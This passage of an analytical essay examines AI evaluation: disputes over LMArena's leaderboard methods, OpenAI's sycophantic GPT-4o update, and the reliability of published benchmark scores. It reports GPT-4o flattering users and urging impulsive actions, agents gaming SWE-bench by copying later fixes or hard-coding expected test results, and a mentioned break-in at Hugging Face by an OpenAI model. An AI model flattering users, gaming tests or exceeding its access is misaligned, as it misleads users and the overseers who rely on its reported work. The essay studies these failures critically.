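Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from simulations, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The 11-point estimate is close to the last row of the table. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require their measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, which luck alone could not produce. The variants would have to differ a great deal in how much people like them.

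The researchers also ran two small tests on the site itself. They submitted the same checkpoint of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, under two names, and it received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. But the result still supports the researchers' argument, because a developer allowed to keep the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model. In the second test, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

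The remaining disagreement is about how developers should use real differences between variants. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, the operators wrote that it is good if testing helps developers fit their models to the preferences of millions of people. If visitors really do prefer one variant, its higher rating is accurate and will hold up under new votes. But comparisons between developers are still unfair if one company picks from 27 variants and another submits its only model. The operators answer that any developer may test as many variants as the site can handle, and that they had helped Cohere test nine models that year. Even with equal access, the winning variant would be the one that best suits Arena's visitors, whose preferences may differ from those of the product's eventual users.

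### Training on Arena's own questions

Private tests also give developers many real requests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. They attribute 29.7% to 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source ones. LMArena complained that the paper undercounts open models, which it puts at 40.9%. The dispute is largely about definitions, since the paper's two open categories total 38.6%.

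These requests help a developer prepare because visitors send some of them again. Of the requests that Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model three times, varying the share of Arena data in the SFT mixture but keeping the number of training steps the same. GPT-4o judged the resulting models against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Arena-Hard prompts.

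| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The model with the most Arena data more than doubled its win rate and lost 0.6 points on MMLU, so it would pass a paired test with a margin of one or two points. Oddly, the model with only 30% Arena data lost more, at 2.1 points. Part of that pattern may be chance, since each mixture had only one training run.

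Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gain is specific to Arena and does not generalize. MMLU can't settle this, because there is little reason to expect better chat data to improve a model's knowledge of law or anatomy. A preference test on requests from another source would have been more informative. LMArena objects that a judge model scored the answers instead of site visitors, so the experiment doesn't show an equal gain on the live site. The main warning for developers still holds despite both objections. If the training requests and the preference benchmark come from the same source, a higher win rate may be weak evidence of what other users prefer.

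### Models that leave the ranking

Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating is based on the questions users asked before it was retired, but those questions change over time. Requests in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but left the site early may therefore have too low a rating, which would also distort the ratings of models compared indirectly through it.

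In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. The researchers had given the models very uneven skills, so that one model beat another in 90% of comparisons on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation shows that retiring a model can distort a ranking, though real models are unlikely to differ so sharply.

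### Arena's present rules and position

Arena has adopted some of the reforms that Singh and colleagues proposed. It keeps a public list of retired models. If it tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the model's score as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release, which addresses the problem of scores inflated by luck. A developer who wants a rating shortly before a release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. This rule would have applied to a case like Llama 4's.

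Arena still lets developers test several variants under anonymous labels, with no fixed limit, and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena also gives developers the conversations from these tests. It shows new and leading models more often and says it reweights the votes to keep this from biasing the ratings. Outsiders can check part of the calculation, because Arena publishes its rating code and a fraction of its data, but they can't see how many variants lost.

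Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualized revenue. The service sells AI laboratories detailed analyses drawn from visitors' feedback, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, which cites TechCrunch. Arena therefore has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from companies whose models it ranks, though neither report presents evidence that payment has changed a rating.

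Arena has also begun to measure more than preference. Its *Product Changelog* records a July 2026 ranking that combines preference with factual accuracy. A newer index counts unauthorized actions, false attributions and false claims to have finished a task. The changelog also announces AutoEvals, which ranks models with reward models fitted to millions of votes. These automatic ratings will take fewer resources than votes, but they bring back the risk of reward over-optimization.

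### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI published two accounts of its failed update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and more detailed account, explains how the company reviewed updates before release, including three checks related to preference and capability.

| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result for this update |
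|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, especially on behaviour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |

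In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. Because assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance and by the model they receive, so the test gives much better evidence of cause than a public ranking. The test doesn't show which part of an update caused the difference, and this update combined several changes.

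Some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and was researching related behaviour, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It had to decide whether a few testers' vague sense that something was wrong justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well.

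The release of the GPT‑4o update began on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, 28 April, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

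In its first account, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in training. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account reports an experiment that removes one change at a time.

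OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also said it would add a test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early, and explain the known limitations of smaller updates. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

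### The half of the paired rule that failed

The case casts doubt on the rule's second half, the assumption that a higher preference score means better answers, but not on the first half. OpenAI does not say that mathematics or coding got worse, and publishes no scores from before or after the update. Based on the available description, the update belongs in the "capability held, preference rose" cell of the table in the first section. The suspected causes listed there were length and layout, and this case adds agreement with the user.

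Thumbs-up ratings were part of both the training reward and the A/B test, so the test partly measured whether training had raised the ratings it rewarded. A larger A/B test with the same measures would not have helped much. A more accurate judge model would not have solved the problem either, because the favourable verdicts came from real users.

Harmful answers can even add to the apparent gain. Suppose, for example, that in 2% of conversations a user wants approval for a reckless plan, and these users prefer the new model's answer 90% of the time because it approves. In all other conversations, people prefer the new model 51% of the time. The overall win rate is then 51.8%, and nearly half of the gain over an even result comes from the conversations in which the new model does harm. Collecting more votes would make the 51.8% estimate more precise but would not reveal the harm.

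A direct test is more promising. The developer could ask both checkpoints to assess the same business plan, presented once as the user's own and once as a rival's, and count how often the assessment changes. It could then set a limit on any increase in that count, as it does for a fall in GSM8K score. Results from Arena's BullshitBench, which tests whether models challenge a false premise or accept it, suggest that such tests can separate models well. Across more than 80 models, the share of responses that clearly objected ranged from 2% to 91%.

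Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the scores over the testers. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but the case is known because the update failed. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say in its accounts how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A vague objection may be a good reason to delay a release and look for the cause, but one failure doesn't show that it should always outweigh an A/B test.

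Capability scores can mislead in deployed systems too, especially now that models act as agents in many tests. Lambert reports that in 24% of its attempts at SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real software, one open model searched the project's version history for the later fix. Other agents wrote the expected test results directly into their code. He also mentions the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model in July 2026. If post-training makes a model more inclined to take such shortcuts, its coding score can stay level or rise while it gets worse at repairing software. Evaluators need to remove access to the answers and read a sample of what the agent did.

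### What developers publish now

Lambert says that laboratories try to improve their models on 50 or more internal evaluations and report only some of them at release. The published ones may not have guided the training. He describes internal evaluations mainly as training targets, and says that a good one has enough statistical power to help developers choose between models. Laboratories still use A/B tests and ratings from human votes for qualities that benchmarks can't capture. This is one well-placed researcher's account, and outsiders can do little to check it.

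An outside reader usually can't tell which public benchmarks a developer used to guide training and which it kept for a final check. Scores on benchmarks that guided training are likely to overstate progress, for the same reason that the best of 27 variants gets too high a rating. Lambert considers comparisons by OpenAI and Anthropic fairly reliable and those by many other companies less so.

Even honest scores from two announcements are hard to compare, because the result depends on the whole system around the model. Lambert gives several examples:

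| What changed | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The software that guides Claude Opus 4.6 through one ARC-AGI-3 environment | 0% without it, 97.1% with a version written for the task |
| Repairs to three bugs in the program running Kimi K2 | Successful tool calls rose from below 20% to 99.9% |
| Time limits three to five times as long for GPT-5.2 on Terminal-Bench 2 | Gain of 6 to 15 points |

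All of this can vary between two companies' announcements, although a developer can hold it constant when comparing its own checkpoints. Lambert advises treating a gap of about one point between announced scores as noise. Repeating the tests independently is expensive, since a thorough run of a modern set of agent tests can cost more than $100,000.

Open models are easier to examine than closed ones. The Allen Institute for AI released SFT and DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 alongside the finished models, so anyone can run the same tests immediately before and after preference training. For a closed model, outsiders can compare only finished releases, so they can't isolate the effect of preference training. OpenAI described the GPT-4o update in unusual detail, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison because they have neither the checkpoints nor the A/B test results.
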